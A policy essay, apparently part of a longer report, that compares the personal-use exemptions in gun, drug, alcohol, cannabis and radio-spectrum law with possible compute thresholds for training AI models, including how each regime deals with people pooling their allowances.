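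A privately made firearm is one made by someone without a manufacturer's licence, usually with no serial number. Newspapers call them ghost guns. In 2017 police reported about 1,600 of them to federal authorities after finding them in criminal cases. By 2023 the yearly figure had reached almost 27,500, according to Justice Department figures reported in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026).

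A seventeenfold rise is hard to dismiss, but the figures depend on what police recognise and report, so better reporting would also raise them. They don't show how many of the guns came from 3D printers or how many of the people caught with a gun had made it themselves. Who made the gun matters here because the exemption never covered people who build guns to sell. The figures also leave out guns that hobbyists made and kept at home.

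ATF responded in 2022 with a rule for sellers. A company selling kits that buyers could readily turn into working guns now needed a federal licence, and had to put serial numbers on the guns, record its sales and run background checks. Buyers could still finish the guns at home. ATF also expected sellers to split kits into separate purchases, so it said in guidance that it would consider together everything a seller made available, including its marketing, and warned that some arrangements could be evidence of a wilful violation.

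The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025. The Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that this includes at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, one valid application was enough to uphold it. The justices did not say which products the rule covers, and the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* notes that kits needing special tools or expertise may fall outside it.

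In August 2026, Chief Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in northern Texas ruled against ATF on the constitutional question, which had remained open. He held that two key provisions were too vague and violated the Second Amendment, relying partly on a long American tradition of making guns at home. His order covers only four products and protects only the company Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, according to Josh C in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. It could come to protect more people, since it extends to the foundation's future members.

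A gun kit is like an open-weight model in that the supplier makes most of the product and the person at home finishes it. The 2022 rule put the duties on the supplier and kept the home maker's exemption, much as the EU's one-third rule leaves responsibility with the original developer when somebody fine-tunes a large model. But a kit seller can check each buyer before shipping, whereas a developer can't control who gets a model's parameters after publishing them.

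### Printers that block gun parts

About a third of the states ban or regulate home-made guns without serial numbers. Federal law doesn't set a number of guns above which a maker needs a licence, but California requires a state licence for anyone who makes more than three a year, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023). The state also bans everyone except licensed manufacturers from making even one gun with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine.

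Enforcing that ban means finding out what people do with a machine in their garage. In May 2026, New York became the first state to put the duty on the machine's seller instead. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) prohibits selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". This software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and stop the job if they were too similar. The definition of a printer also includes machines that cut material away under the control of a digital file.

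The ban on sales isn't in force yet. A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, officials have nine months after that to write the rules, and the ban begins a year later. If everyone used all the time allowed, the ban would start around the middle of 2029. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) adds that officials don't have to issue rules while the working group considers the technology infeasible.

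California's AB 2047, which the governor signed on 26 September 2026, is more tentative still. Earlier drafts, collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), set a 2029 date for the sales ban and made it a crime to disable the blocking software, but the final law does neither. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the duty begins only if ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard that shows the technology is feasible. If it hasn't done so by July 2029, the state may stop checking. Printers that people already own are exempt (Udinmwen, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, 2026).

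Supporters such as the gun-control group Everytown say police are recovering more and more printed guns in California. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) called the bill groundbreaking. Critics mostly doubt that it can work. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, accepts the aim, but his *3D Printer Surveillance* compares the method to copy protection on films and music, describing both as attempts to stop general-purpose computers "from doing specific things". The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the software's effect on everybody else. Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, calls it surveillance and censorship of artists, researchers and hobbyists.

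The critics have the stronger technical argument so far, since both legislatures provided for the possibility that the software won't work. The New York law also reverses the usual position of amateurs and professionals. Someone with both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence can get the attorney general's permission to buy an unrestricted printer, but a teacher who prints plastic dinosaurs can't.

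The AI equivalent of a 3D printer that blocks gun parts would be a graphics card that checked each training job and stopped the dangerous ones. Such a card would be harder to build. Printer software can compare a part's shape with a gun receiver's, although a bracket or a hinge may look much the same. A graphics card performs the same kinds of multiplication whether it is training a model on somebody's letters or on pathogens, so the software would also have to examine people's private data.

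### Renting the machine

Some hobbyists have a blank receiver but no milling machine, so they pay to use someone else's. A shop would let a customer bring in the blank, show him what to do and have him start the machine himself. The shop could then say that the customer had made the gun and needed no licence because it was for his own use.

ATF rejected this argument in Ruling 2015-1, the 2015 ruling on machine shops. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

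1. Machining a blank into a working receiver is manufacturing.
2. The shop has "dominion and control" over the machine, because it decides who may use it and how. It is therefore manufacturing too, even if the customer presses the button.
3. When the shop hands over the finished receiver, it distributes a firearm.
4. A business that does this needs a manufacturer's licence, and must mark the guns and keep records.

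ATF worried that people could otherwise have untraceable guns made commercially. The ruling expressly covers associations and societies, so hobbyists can't avoid it by forming a club to own the machine.

The third step is the weakest. ATF accepts that a gunsmith who returns a repaired gun has not distributed a gun, but it argues that machining a blank is different because it creates a firearm that did not exist before. Small Arms Review's *ATF Publishes Ruling 2015-1 with New Rules* describes this as a reversal of ATF's longstanding position. NRA-ILA (2015) complained that ATF had rewritten the statute's definition of manufacturing, and that any business renting out tools would apparently have to make sure nobody used them to make a gun.

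Cloud computing fits the ruling quite closely. When a student rents eight data-centre chips for a weekend, the cloud company owns the chips, decides who may use them, charges for the time and lets her download the finished model. By ATF's reasoning, the company would be a developer of that model, even though she chose the data and started the training run.

This would change little for her project under a law with a high threshold, because a run that small creates no duties for anyone. Under a law with no threshold, like California's AB 2013, the cloud provider might have to provide a summary of training data for every model its customers put online. The change would matter most for frontier training on rented chips, where the provider would share the duties of a customer who might be abroad or hard to find. Legislators who copied the ruling would have to count compute separately for each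 model. If they added up all the compute a provider's customers used, thousands of students could together make the provider count as a frontier developer.

A machinist can see that a workpiece is a gun part, but a cloud company that knows how many chip-hours a customer used often cannot tell what the customer computed without looking into private data. This is a reason to give cloud companies narrower duties than machine shops have, perhaps limited to customers who rent on a very large scale.

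The ruling also treats owners better than renters. A hobbyist who uses his own milling machine keeps the personal-use exemption, but if he pays to use a shop's machine, the gun gets a serial number and an entry in the shop's records. Applied to computing, this would favour people who can afford their own hardware. It would also do little about pooling. If ten thousand volunteers trained a model on their own graphics cards, the organiser's server might assign the work, but each volunteer could unplug at any time, so the organiser would hardly have dominion and control over the machines.

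### Machine guns

Machine guns get no personal-use exemption. Since 1986, federal law has barred private individuals from possessing them, except for those lawfully owned before the ban took effect. Someone who builds even one for a private collection and never shows it to anyone commits a crime. The legal definition of a machine gun includes parts designed to convert an ordinary gun into one, and these parts can be small enough to print at home.

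Here the law applies to the object itself, so its definition has to be exact. ATF once counted bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire very quickly, as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court held that rifles fitted with them did not meet the statutory definition, however fast they fired, and ATF has since removed bump stocks from its own definition. Nvidia's A800 chip similarly fell just outside the 2022 export limits.

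A test of purpose is hard to apply because examining a gun doesn't reveal why it was made. A home-made rifle is legal if its maker meant to keep it but illegal if he was making stock for a business, so police must look for advertisements, payments or a pattern of sales.

Both weaknesses would carry over to computing. A personal-use exemption would keep protecting someone who fine-tunes models at home, however fast her graphics card became, but read literally it would also protect a billionaire who trained a frontier model for his own amusement. An exemption for consumer GPUs would avoid questions of motive but would also cover a warehouse full of gaming cards. Gun law combines the two approaches by exempting personal making in general but withdrawing the exemption for the weapons Congress considers most dangerous. An AI law could likewise exempt personal training up to 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of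 that size costs so much that the limit would affect hardly any hobbyists today.

Gun owners can also rely on constitutional text that computer owners lack. On 19 November, the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Deare* (2026) that the Second Amendment covers selling guns as well as keeping them. It sent a man's conviction for conspiring to deal without a licence back to the trial court, which must reconsider whether the licensing law is constitutional. O'Connor's ruling on kits rests on the same amendment. Yet the machine gun ban has lasted forty years. Its latest challengers argue that it exceeds Congress's commerce power, and in *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026) they asked the full Fifth Circuit to hear their appeal at once. The judges refused in November by nine votes to eight.

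## How do drug and alcohol laws set personal amounts?

Drug and alcohol laws usually set an amount, whereas federal gun law sets no number of home-made guns above which the maker needs a licence. A user and a dealer may carry the same substance, and the quantity is often the first thing the police can measure. Some laws limit how much a person may possess, while others limit how much people may make at home or how much of an ingredient they may buy.

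### Ten days' supply

In 2000 Portugal passed a law that made buying or possessing drugs for personal use an administrative offence. Users would go before a local commission instead of a criminal court, as long as they had no more than an average user needs for ten days.

Portuguese law didn't provide for someone who had fifteen days' supply of a drug and didn't intend to sell any. According to Godinho (2024), in *A Lei n.º 55/2023 de 8 de setembro*, courts variously treated this as no offence, an administrative offence, a crime of consumption, or even trafficking, which carries four to twelve years in prison. One legal commentator called the no-offence reading absurd because it punished the person with less of the drug and let off the person with more. In 2008 the Supreme Court chose the crime of consumption, with up to a year in prison or a fine. Several judges dissented, and one objected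 that the decision violated the principle that only a statute can create a crime.

Ten days' supply had become a firm limit, and a person who exceeded it was a criminal even if everybody agreed that the drugs were for personal use. Under a law in force since October 2023, possession for one's own use is an administrative offence whatever the amount. Having more than ten days' supply is now only an indication that the person may have had another purpose. If the drugs prove to have been for personal use alone, the authorities must drop the case or acquit, and send the person to the commission.

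Judges mostly have to infer the purpose. According to Godinho, they consider how the drugs were packaged, whether the person had scales or rolling papers, what the drugs cost compared with the person's means, and how much the person claims to use. Some appeal courts had begun to reason this way before the new law. In February 2023, a Lisbon court heard the case of a man whose drugs would make 27 doses, according to an expert, and decided that this was ten days' supply for someone with his habits.

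The law firm PLMJ thinks the change reversed the burden of proof, so that the police must now show that the drugs were for trafficking. But the text requires somebody to show that the drugs were only for personal use, and it doesn't specify who.

With a firm limit, people know in advance what they may have. If the limit is only evidence, a heavy user can explain why he has so much, but he may have to do it in court. The EU's AI Act treats amounts of training compute as evidence, since 10²³ FLOP only indicates that a model is general-purpose, and a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. But training compute is evidence of how capable a model is, whereas the amount of a drug is evidence of whether someone plans to sell it. Good intentions therefore won't help a provider much in contesting the presumption, because it has to argue about what the model can do.

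### Oregon's reversal

Oregon's Measure 110, which voters approved in 2020, set a fixed personal amount for each drug, such as less than one gram of heroin or two grams of methamphetamine. It reduced the penalty for possessing these small amounts of hard drugs to a $100 fine, which people could avoid by completing a health assessment. Making and distributing drugs remained crimes, as Ballotpedia's *Drug decriminalization to recriminalization* explains.

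Oregon's decriminalization of drug possession lasted less than four years. The state Senate voted 21 to 8 on 1 March 2024 to make possession a crime again, and the new law, HB 4002, took effect that September. The Portland television station KGW reported that the money for treatment had arrived late while fentanyl spread across the state, and that legislators faced a possible ballot initiative to undo decriminalization. Axios' *Oregon Legislature reverses drug decriminalization* (2024) adds that business leaders wanted tougher penalties. Opponents warned that the change would harm people trying to quit and fall hardest on people of colour. The Drug Policy Alliance's *Oregon’s Drug Recriminalization Will Cycle People in and Out of Jail* (2024) predicted that users would go to jail without getting any treatment.

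The argument was mainly about drug use itself, and much less about whether the gram limits were right. Lawmakers can repeal an exemption that works as intended once the public stops tolerating the conduct it protects. They could repeal an exemption for home computing after one serious incident involving a model trained at home, even if the law's threshold had nothing to do with the incident.

The Oregon Legislature's *HB 4002 A Staff Measure Summary* describes the bill's definition of drug delivery as based on *State v. Boyd*, a 1988 decision that later courts had rejected. Under *Boyd*, someone who possessed drugs and intended to sell them had already committed the crime of delivery, and a large quantity could help prove that intention. So quantity can still serve as evidence in Oregon, although the state no longer has firm limits for users.

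### Beer, wine and plants

American federal law lets adults make beer and wine at home for their own use without paying tax. A household with one adult may make 100 gallons of each a year, and a household with two or more may make 200. A hundred gallons of beer is about 1,070 ordinary bottles, or nearly three a day. The law has no allowance for spirits, so the hobby distillers now before the Supreme Court had to challenge the ban on home distilling.

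Several American states allow people to grow cannabis at home, although *Raich* confirmed that Congress may forbid it. Home growers usually have a limit on the number of plants:

| Where | Home allowance | How it grows with the number of adults |
|---|---|---|
| United States, beer and wine | 100 gallons of each a year | Doubles with a second adult, then stops |
| United States, spirits | None | – |
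| California, cannabis | Six plants | Does not grow |
| Colorado, cannabis | Six plants per adult | Generally stops at twelve |
| Canada, non-medical cannabis | Four plants, where the province allows it | Does not grow |
| Germany, cannabis | Three plants per adult | Grows with each adult |
| Portugal, cannabis | None; growing for one's own use is still a crime | – |

A household cap is a simple aggregation rule, because it counts everyone's plants together. Six students who share a house in California may grow six plants in total, while six in Germany may grow eighteen, because the German limit is three per person. The German law, reproduced in Lexmea's *Konsumcannabisgesetz*, also forbids home growers to pass any of their crop on to others, so the German students may not share their harvests with each other.

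The beer limit applies to a year's output, but the cannabis limits apply to the number of plants alive at one time. Someone with three plants can harvest them and start again, and the limit doesn't cap the total they produce over ten years. The beer limit resembles a threshold in FLOP, and the cannabis limits resemble a threshold in FLOP/s.

Home brewers don't have to register or report what they make. The tax on a few extra gallons is small, and people rarely want to drink much more than the law allows, so the government has little reason to check. Cannabis sells for far more by weight than beer, and the authorities have had more trouble with people who combine their cannabis allowances.

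### When growers combine

Michigan has let patients combine their allowances since voters approved medical cannabis in 2008. A patient may grow up to 12 plants or have a registered caregiver grow them, and one caregiver may grow for up to five patients. A caregiver may therefore grow 60 plants, or 72 if the caregiver is also a patient. The state limits the size of these pools by capping the number of patients per caregiver, and it can identify the caregiver through registration.

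Canada set a much looser limit for medical growers. Patients can register to grow cannabis for themselves or name somebody to grow it for them, and a doctor or nurse practitioner decides how many grams a day they need. A formula converts that amount into a number of plants, generally five per daily gram indoors. According to Health Canada's *Guidance on personal production of cannabis for medical purposes*, one person may grow under at most two registrations, and one site may have at most four.

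A site limited to four patients can still be large, because the rules set no maximum daily amount for any one patient. Health Canada's *Data on cannabis for medical purposes* shows that in March 2025 practitioners had authorised an average of 33.4 grams a day for registered growers and 2.5 grams for patients who bought from licensed sellers. At 33.4 grams, one patient may grow 167 plants indoors, and four patients on one site may grow 668. A few practitioners had authorised 100 grams or more, and four patients with that authorisation could grow at least 2,000 plants.

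The Expert Panel's *Legislative Review of the Cannabis Act*, written for the Canadian government, found sites with thousands of plants, comparable to commercial farms but with none of the security that commercial growers must provide. The police also struggled to tell whether each patient on a shared site was obeying the law. The panel advised cutting the limit on registrations per site from four to one.

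Health Canada has told doctors there is evidence that criminals use some of the sites. Manitoba Co-operator's *Canada weighs tighter rules for grow-your-own pot producers* reports that Ontario police seized more than 180,000 plants in raids on illegal facilities, many of which were exploiting personal medical licences. Nobody seems to know how common this is, and the panel called the extent unclear. MJBizDaily's *British Columbia urges ‘rethink’ of Canada’s medical cannabis program* reports that police and provincial sources had cited only anecdotes, such as large raids, and that a patients' advocate called the missing data key to understanding how much cannabis was being diverted. The gap between 33.4 grams and 2.5 may be a sign of misuse, but people who need a lot of cannabis also have more reason to grow it themselves.

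Health Canada has so far dealt with individual growers rather than the cap. Its *Question Period Note* (2026) reports that by the end of March 2025 it had refused or revoked more than 4,100 registrations, about 3,400 of them for public health or safety reasons. The note gives these figures in response to a question about the panel's advice on shared sites, but does not commit Health Canada to following it. Registrations fell from 43,703 in May 2021 to 11,304 in March 2025. The panel thought closer scrutiny of applications had contributed to the decline.

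### The licensed pool

Germany's 2024 cannabis law lets people grow cannabis jointly through an association. The government's explanation, printed by the Bundestag, presents home growing and joint growing as early steps that come before any decision on commercial sales. According to the definition quoted by the Ministerium der Finanzen Rheinland-Pfalz, a state finance ministry, an association must be a registered non-profit club or a cooperative, and its sole purposes must be to grow cannabis jointly, supply it to members for their own use, provide seeds and cuttings, and inform members about prevention.

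An association needs a licence and may have at most 500 members. Each member may receive up to 50 grams a month, so an association could hand out up to 25 kilograms a month. Nobody may belong to two associations, because a member of several could collect several allowances. According to *Merkblatt zur Anlage A1* (2026), a leaflet from Berlin's health office, the Landesamt für Gesundheit und Soziales, associations check this by having each new member declare that he belongs to no other association, and they keep the declaration for three years. A member who lied to two associations might therefore go unnoticed unless somebody compared their membership lists.

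Twenty associations could also rent neighbouring greenhouses and run them as, in effect, one farm for 10,000 people. An amendment reported by the Deutsche Apotheker Zeitung, a pharmacists' newspaper, therefore allows officials to refuse a licence if an association's growing area is in the same building as another's or very close to it. The Bundesarbeitsgemeinschaft Cannabis Anbauvereinigung, which represents growers, explained that the aim was to prevent commercial "plantations", but wanted a definite maximum area so that associations would know what was allowed. Bavaria also limits each district to one association per 6,000 inhabitants, according to Gesetze Bayern's *Zulässige Anzahl an Cannabis-Anbauvereinigungen*.

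These rules make it hard to start an association. The Branchenverband Cannabiswirtschaft, an industry group, objected that they made associations almost impossible in cities, and criticised the requirement that every member take an active part. It predicted that most cannabis production would stay beyond official control. The objection is serious because people who can't join a licensed association may keep buying from dealers.

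An aggregation rule does not settle who should apply for a licence when ten thousand hobbyists train a model together. In Germany, the cannabis association applies, and it has officers and a list of members. A similar rule for computing could require anyone who organises a large pool to register it and record who contributes. This would be harder to enforce, because someone with a graphics card can join a pool in another country without giving a name, whereas a German grower has to collect his cannabis in person.

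### Cold tablets

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but people also use it to make methamphetamine. In 2004 American police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine "lab incidents", which include seizures of laboratories, equipment and dump sites. States began to restrict sales of the medicine that year, and Congress followed in 2006. Under the federal law, a shop may sell a customer no more than 3.6 grams a day, and a customer may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days. Shops must keep the tablets out of customers' reach, check identification and record each sale.

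GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) reports that lab incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007 but had passed 15,000 again by 2010. One of the two main reasons officials gave for the rise was a simpler production method that let addicts make small batches with less pseudoephedrine. Better training methods could weaken a compute threshold in the same way.

The other reason was "smurfing", in which a group of people each buy the legal amount and give it to a producer. Organisers recruited students, pensioners and homeless people, among others. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. In one Tennessee case, at least eight people used more than 70 false identities to collect 664 grams in nine months. Eight people buying 9 grams a month each under their own names would have collected 648 grams, so the false identities did more to hide the buyers than to increase the amount.

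Many states tried to enforce the limits with an electronic system that compared each sale with the customer's earlier purchases, including those in other states that used the system. In 2011 it blocked about 435,000 purchases in eleven states and allowed 15.5 million. It caught people who exceeded their own limit, but smurfs could stay within theirs. Kentucky introduced electronic tracking in June 2008, and its lab incidents rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. Some investigators found their work harder when the system blocked sales, because they had used purchases over the limit as a reason to seek search warrants.

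Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Oregon introduced its rule in 2006, and GAO estimated that, after adjusting for other factors, the rate of incidents there fell by more than 90%. Mississippi followed in July 2010, and its incidents fell by 66% from their peak to about 321 in 2011.

The evidence for the prescription rule is good but not conclusive. Oregon's incidents had already fallen by almost 63% before the rule began, and they also fell substantially in neighbouring states without one. Two other studies from 2012 disagreed with GAO's estimate. Police may also have reported fewer laboratories in 2011 because federal money for cleaning them up had run out. Still, the contrast with the tracking states is large, and all the pseudoephedrine that Oregon police could trace had come from other states.

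Tracking kept the exemption for small purchases and mostly failed to stop pooling, while the prescription rule appears to have worked by removing the exemption. The prescription rule also burdened people with colds. Recorded sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and nobody knows how much of that drop was medicine that would have gone to methamphetamine laboratories. Methamphetamine remained easy to find in Oregon because traffickers brought it in from Mexico and elsewhere.

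### Counting computers

If a law gave each household an allowance of 10²² FLOP a year, roughly what one RTX 4090 would perform running at top speed all year, someone would have to count each household's use. A pharmacist can count tablets because every customer comes to the counter, but no one is in a similar position to monitor a home computer. Inspectors reach only some cannabis growers, even though officials know each grower's address. MMJDaily's *Health Canada carried out almost 900 inspections so far in 2025* (2025) includes both commercial companies and patients in its total of almost 900, while more than 11,000 patients were registered to grow.

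Shops could count graphics cards as they sell them. Micro Center's identity checks on RTX 5090 buyers show that this is practical, though their purpose is to stop exports. But a monthly limit suits cold tablets because people use them up. Graphics cards last for years, so someone who buys one every year may have five working cards after five years. They could also buy used cards from strangers, which no shop would record. A limit on ownership would need a register of every sale, gift and scrapped card. Age reduces the problem somewhat, since old cards are slower and use more electricity for the same work.

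A trained model lasts too. A home brewer's allowance starts again each January, when most of last year's beer is gone. But under a yearly computing limit per household, someone could save a half-trained model in December, continue training it in January, and after ten years have a model that had 10²³ FLOP of training, without ever exceeding the limit. The EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's SB 53 prevent this by counting all the compute that goes into each model, however long the training takes. Officials also don't have to track each household's computing under these rules, at least until many households work on the same model.

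## How does spectrum law let people transmit without a licence?

A Wi-Fi router is a small radio transmitter, and its owner needs no licence to run it. One router is too weak to interfere with receivers far beyond the house. But radio power adds up, and if enough routers transmit at once, they raise the background noice from which every nearby receiver has to pick out its signal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates most American uses of radio, therefore has to consider the combined effect of many transmitters even when nobody has organised them into a pool.

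### The terms of Part 15

Mobile carriers, broadcasters and many other users need a licence for particular frequencies. Under Part 15 of the FCC's regulations, anyone may use approved low-power devices without one. The terms are in eCFR's *General conditions of operation*:

- The device must not cause harmful interference, which means endangering a safety service or seriously degrading or repeatedly interrupting other authorised radio services.
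- Its owner must put up with interference from others, including other unlicensed devices.
- If an FCC representative reports that the device is causing harmful interference, the owner must switch it off until the problem is fixed.
- Nobody gains a right to keep using a frequency because the FCC once approved the device.

Manufacturers have long had to print the first two terms on most devices. The label wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002) includes the warning that the device "must accept any interference received".

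Part 15 limits how strongly a device may transmit and also forbids it from causing harmful interference. The FCC can therefore order an owner to turn off a router that meets every technical limit. The EU's AI Act is loosely similar because the Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. Judging devices by their effects gives owners less certainty, but it lets the FCC act when many lawful transmitters together cause interference.

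### Who has to do the work

Most owners never have to think about these terms, because the manufacturer must get a model approved before selling it. This lets the FCC check one design rather than inspect each owner's device. According to the current eCFR text, makers of Wi-Fi equipment for the 5 and 6 GHz bands must also lock the software so that nobody can reprogram a device to use frequencies or power levels outside its approval.

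eCFR's *Home-built devices* exempts home-built transmitters from approval because their builders can't easily pay for laboratory tests. A builder must make no more than five, for personal use, and must not market them or build them from a kit. Builders should follow good engineering practice as far as they can, and they still have a duty not to interfere. The kit exclusion stops companies from selling unapproved products in pieces. It is stricter than federal gun law, which lets a buyer finish a gun kit at home.

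Amateur radio operators may use far more power, up to 1,500 watts on many bands. In return, they must pass an examination on the rules and on radio theory, and send their call sign at least every ten minutes while on the air. They may not transmit for pay or use codes to hide their messages. The FCC licenses the operator instead of approving the equipment, and amateurs may build their own.

An amateur licence for computing might let a hobbyist exceed the usual limit after passing a test and registering. A ban on paid use, like the one in amateur radio, would keep companies out. But the openness that amateur radio requires would defeat the purpose of training a model at home to keep letters private. Call signs would also be less useful for computing, because people outside the house can't hear a training run as they can a radio transmission.

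### A Part 15 for graphics cards

The FCC regulates computers because their circuits give off radio noise, and it already distinguishes home computers from business ones. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) puts machines marketed for homes, including personal computers, in Class B, even if somebody uses them in an office. Machines marketed only for businesses are in Class A. BIS uses a similar test to separate gaming cards from data-centre chips, but the FCC applies its stricter noise limits to the home machines, since a home computer is likely to be near a neighbour's television.

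A legislature could regulate graphics cards in the same way by requiring the maker to get each new model approved before sale. An approved home card would have to be badly suited to large clusters, perhaps because it lacked fast connections to other cards, and its software would have to resist attempts to remove that limit. The buyer could then train anything on it without a licence. Officials would deal with a handful of chip designers and would have no reason to enter anyone's home.

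This would be a firmer test than how a card was marketed, but the workshops in China that rebuild gaming cards for data-centre racks show that owners can undo a design. The limits would also affect an enthusiast who links two cards to run a large open-weight model. And the order to switch off, which supports the rest of Part 15, would be hard to copy. When a transmitter causes interference, somebody whose receiver has stopped working complains, and engineers can trace the source from the street. A training run disturbs nobody while it is happening, and if the finished model is dangerous, the harm comes later and perhaps in another country.

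### Phone companies on Wi-Fi's frequencies

Mobile carriers pay heavily at auction for their own frequencies. In the 2010s they wanted to move some of their traffic onto the free frequencies that Wi-Fi uses, with LTE-U, a version of the 4G phone standard for unlicensed bands. Axios' *FCC clears first devices using LTE-U technology* (2017) notes that some in the industry resisted LTE-U to protect Wi-Fi.

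The FCC approved the first LTE-U equipment, from Ericsson and Nokia, on 22 February 2017, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC Authorizes First LTE-U Devices*. TV Technology's *FCC OK’s First Unlicensed LTE in 5 GHz* gives the output of Ericsson's base station as about 0.12 watts. A national phone network could therefore use many small transmitters to stay within a limit that many people associated with home routers. T-Mobile planned to start using LTE-U that spring.

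Wi-Fi users had no legal defence against interference from LTE-U, because unlicensed devices have no protection from one another. CommLawBlog's *Wi-Fi Holds Its Breath as FCC OKs LTE-U* (2017) explains that the FCC doesn't consider whether a new device will interfere with Wi-Fi when deciding whether to approve it. The LTE-U equipment did pass a test plan that the companies worked out, which gives some reassurance about Wi-Fi's performance, but only because the companies cooperated voluntarily.

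Amateur radio's ban on paid use would have kept the carriers out. Part 15 limits power regardless of who is transmitting or why, so it admits anyone who can work with small, low-power transmitters. The same neutrality can also hurt companies. In June 2025, Cisco and HP Enterprise asked the FCC to restrict a new class of portable devices that might disturb office Wi-Fi. The FCC refused the following January, writing in *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) that businesses could not expect to manage a shared band for their own benefit.

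One part of the Wi-Fi rules does count an operator's devices together. Before installing more than 1,000 outdoor access points in the 5.15 to 5.25 GHz band, an operator must send the FCC a letter accepting that it will have to correct any harmful interference to licensed services, but it doesn't need permission. Ericsson's base station was approved in that band for indoor use only, so a carrier could have installed 10,000 of them without sending the letter. More than 1,000 households with one outdoor access point each would not have to send one either.

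It matters less if companies start using an exemption below a compute threshold than if they start using unlicensed radio bands. A thousand base stations add to the noise whether or not they belong to one network, but a company that trains a thousand small, separate models has not trained a frontier model.

### Adding up the routers

In April 2020 the FCC opened the 6 GHz band to unlicensed devices. Nearly 100,000 licensed microwave links already used the band, some of them for emergency dispatch, power grids, pipelines and trains. S&P Global reported power companies' warning that a large number of new users could disrupt the communications that keep the grid safe. The FCC had to decide whether to limit the combined effect of all the new devices, and in *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2020) it reached a different answer for each kind of risk.

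The FCC saw no need to add up the signals from the stronger outdoor devices, because the nearest transmitter would cause most of the interference. In open space, a transmitter ten times as far away delivers a hundredth of the power, and buildings and trees weaken its signal further. The FCC considered it enough to keep each device away from the microwave receivers it might disturb.

Satellite companies asked for a cap on the total power of all devices. The FCC refused because enforcing a cap would require knowing where every outdoor antenna pointed, how strongly it transmitted and for how much of the time. Instead it set a stricter limit on individual devices by restricting how much power each outdoor access point could send steeply upwards.

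Indoor routers were the hardest case, since nobody would know where they were. The FCC accepted that their combined interference could matter, but objected to adding up every router's full power, because routers transmit in short bursts. In data from 500,000 Wi-Fi access points, each was active 0.4% of the time on average. The FCC relied mainly on a simulation by CableLabs, a non-profit that supports broadband providers. The simulation placed about 800,000 routers around New York City and drew each one's activity, surroundings and other features from realistic ranges. CableLabs ran it 1,500 times, and none of the 1.2 billion simulated routers caused harmful interference to a microwave tower.

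AT&T, which held licences in the band, submitted six worst-case examples in which a router could disturb a tower. The FCC's cautious benchmark was that interference should stay below about a quarter of the receiver's own background noise. The dispute was largely about assumptions. In one example, AT&T calculated interference of about 110 times the noise, while the FCC calculated 3% of the noise. The largest part of the difference came from the FCC's assumption that trees and buildings would block some of the signal. The FCC had also chosen a power limit a quarter of the one AT&T had assumed. Even with the FCC's figures, one of the six examples exceeded the benchmark, but the FCC thought so many unlucky conditions were unlikely to occur together.

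The FCC also made manufacturers design these routers for indoor use only. The routers may not have batteries, weatherproofing or removable antennas, and they must check that a channel is free before transmitting.

### What the court accepted

AT&T, electric utilities, public-safety officials and broadcasters sued, and in December 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected almost all of their arguments. Judge Tatel (2021), in *AT&T Services, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote that the challengers had held the FCC to a standard it never adopted. The agency had promised that the risk of harmful interference would be insignificant, not zero. The design rules for routers therefore had to make outdoor use impractical, but not impossible.

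The challengers also doubted that the FCC could find an offending router among hundreds of millions of devices on private property, and thought its methods were better suited to pirate radio stations. The court accepted the FCC's assurance that field agents with monitoring equipment could investigate, and added that the challengers could come back if this failed. Because the court was deferring to the FCC's technical judgement, the ruling is better evidence that the approach was lawful than that enforcement would work.

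Broadcasters won on one point. They had told the FCC that unlicensed devices had already made part of the 2.4 GHz band unusable for their mobile equipment, and the FCC had not answered them. The court ordered the FCC to respond but left the new rules in force. The FCC responded in 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had opened the broadcasters' parts of the 6 GHz band to another class of unlicensed device.

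A court might likewise accept an exemption for home computing that left some small risk. The engineering argument applies less well to computing. Distance keeps a router from interfering much with a microwave tower, but it doesn't reduce what a FLOP adds to a model's training compute. Regulators also couldn't rely on graphics cards being idle most of the time, because the organiser of a pool would look for idle cards, as the volunteers who searched for encryption keys did.

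### More power, more supervision

The 6 GHz rules now have several steps, and a device that transmits more strongly usually needs closer control:

| Type of device | Maximum radiated power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Very low power | 0.025 watts | Not fixed to outdoor poles or buildings |
| Geofenced, added in January 2026 | 0.25 watts | Must track its location and avoid protected frequencies there |
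| Indoor router | 1 watt, on the widest channel | Indoor use only, with the design limits above |
| Standard power | 4 watts | Must register and check a database daily |

A standard-power device sends the database its location, antenna height and serial number, usually without any effort from its owner. If it can't reach the database, it must stop transmitting by the end of the following day. The FCC can also order the database's operator to cut off a particular device.

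The utility Evergy wanted the FCC to wait before adding the geofenced devices. It feared a gradual rise in background noise and said that finding the devices responsible might be impossible. The FCC replied that Evergy had offered no technical analysis and that the agency had received no interference complaints about the standard-power devices. But the databases had been in commercial use for less than two years. The lack of complaints also covers only devices that register, so it is little evidence about indoor routers, which don't have to be in a database.

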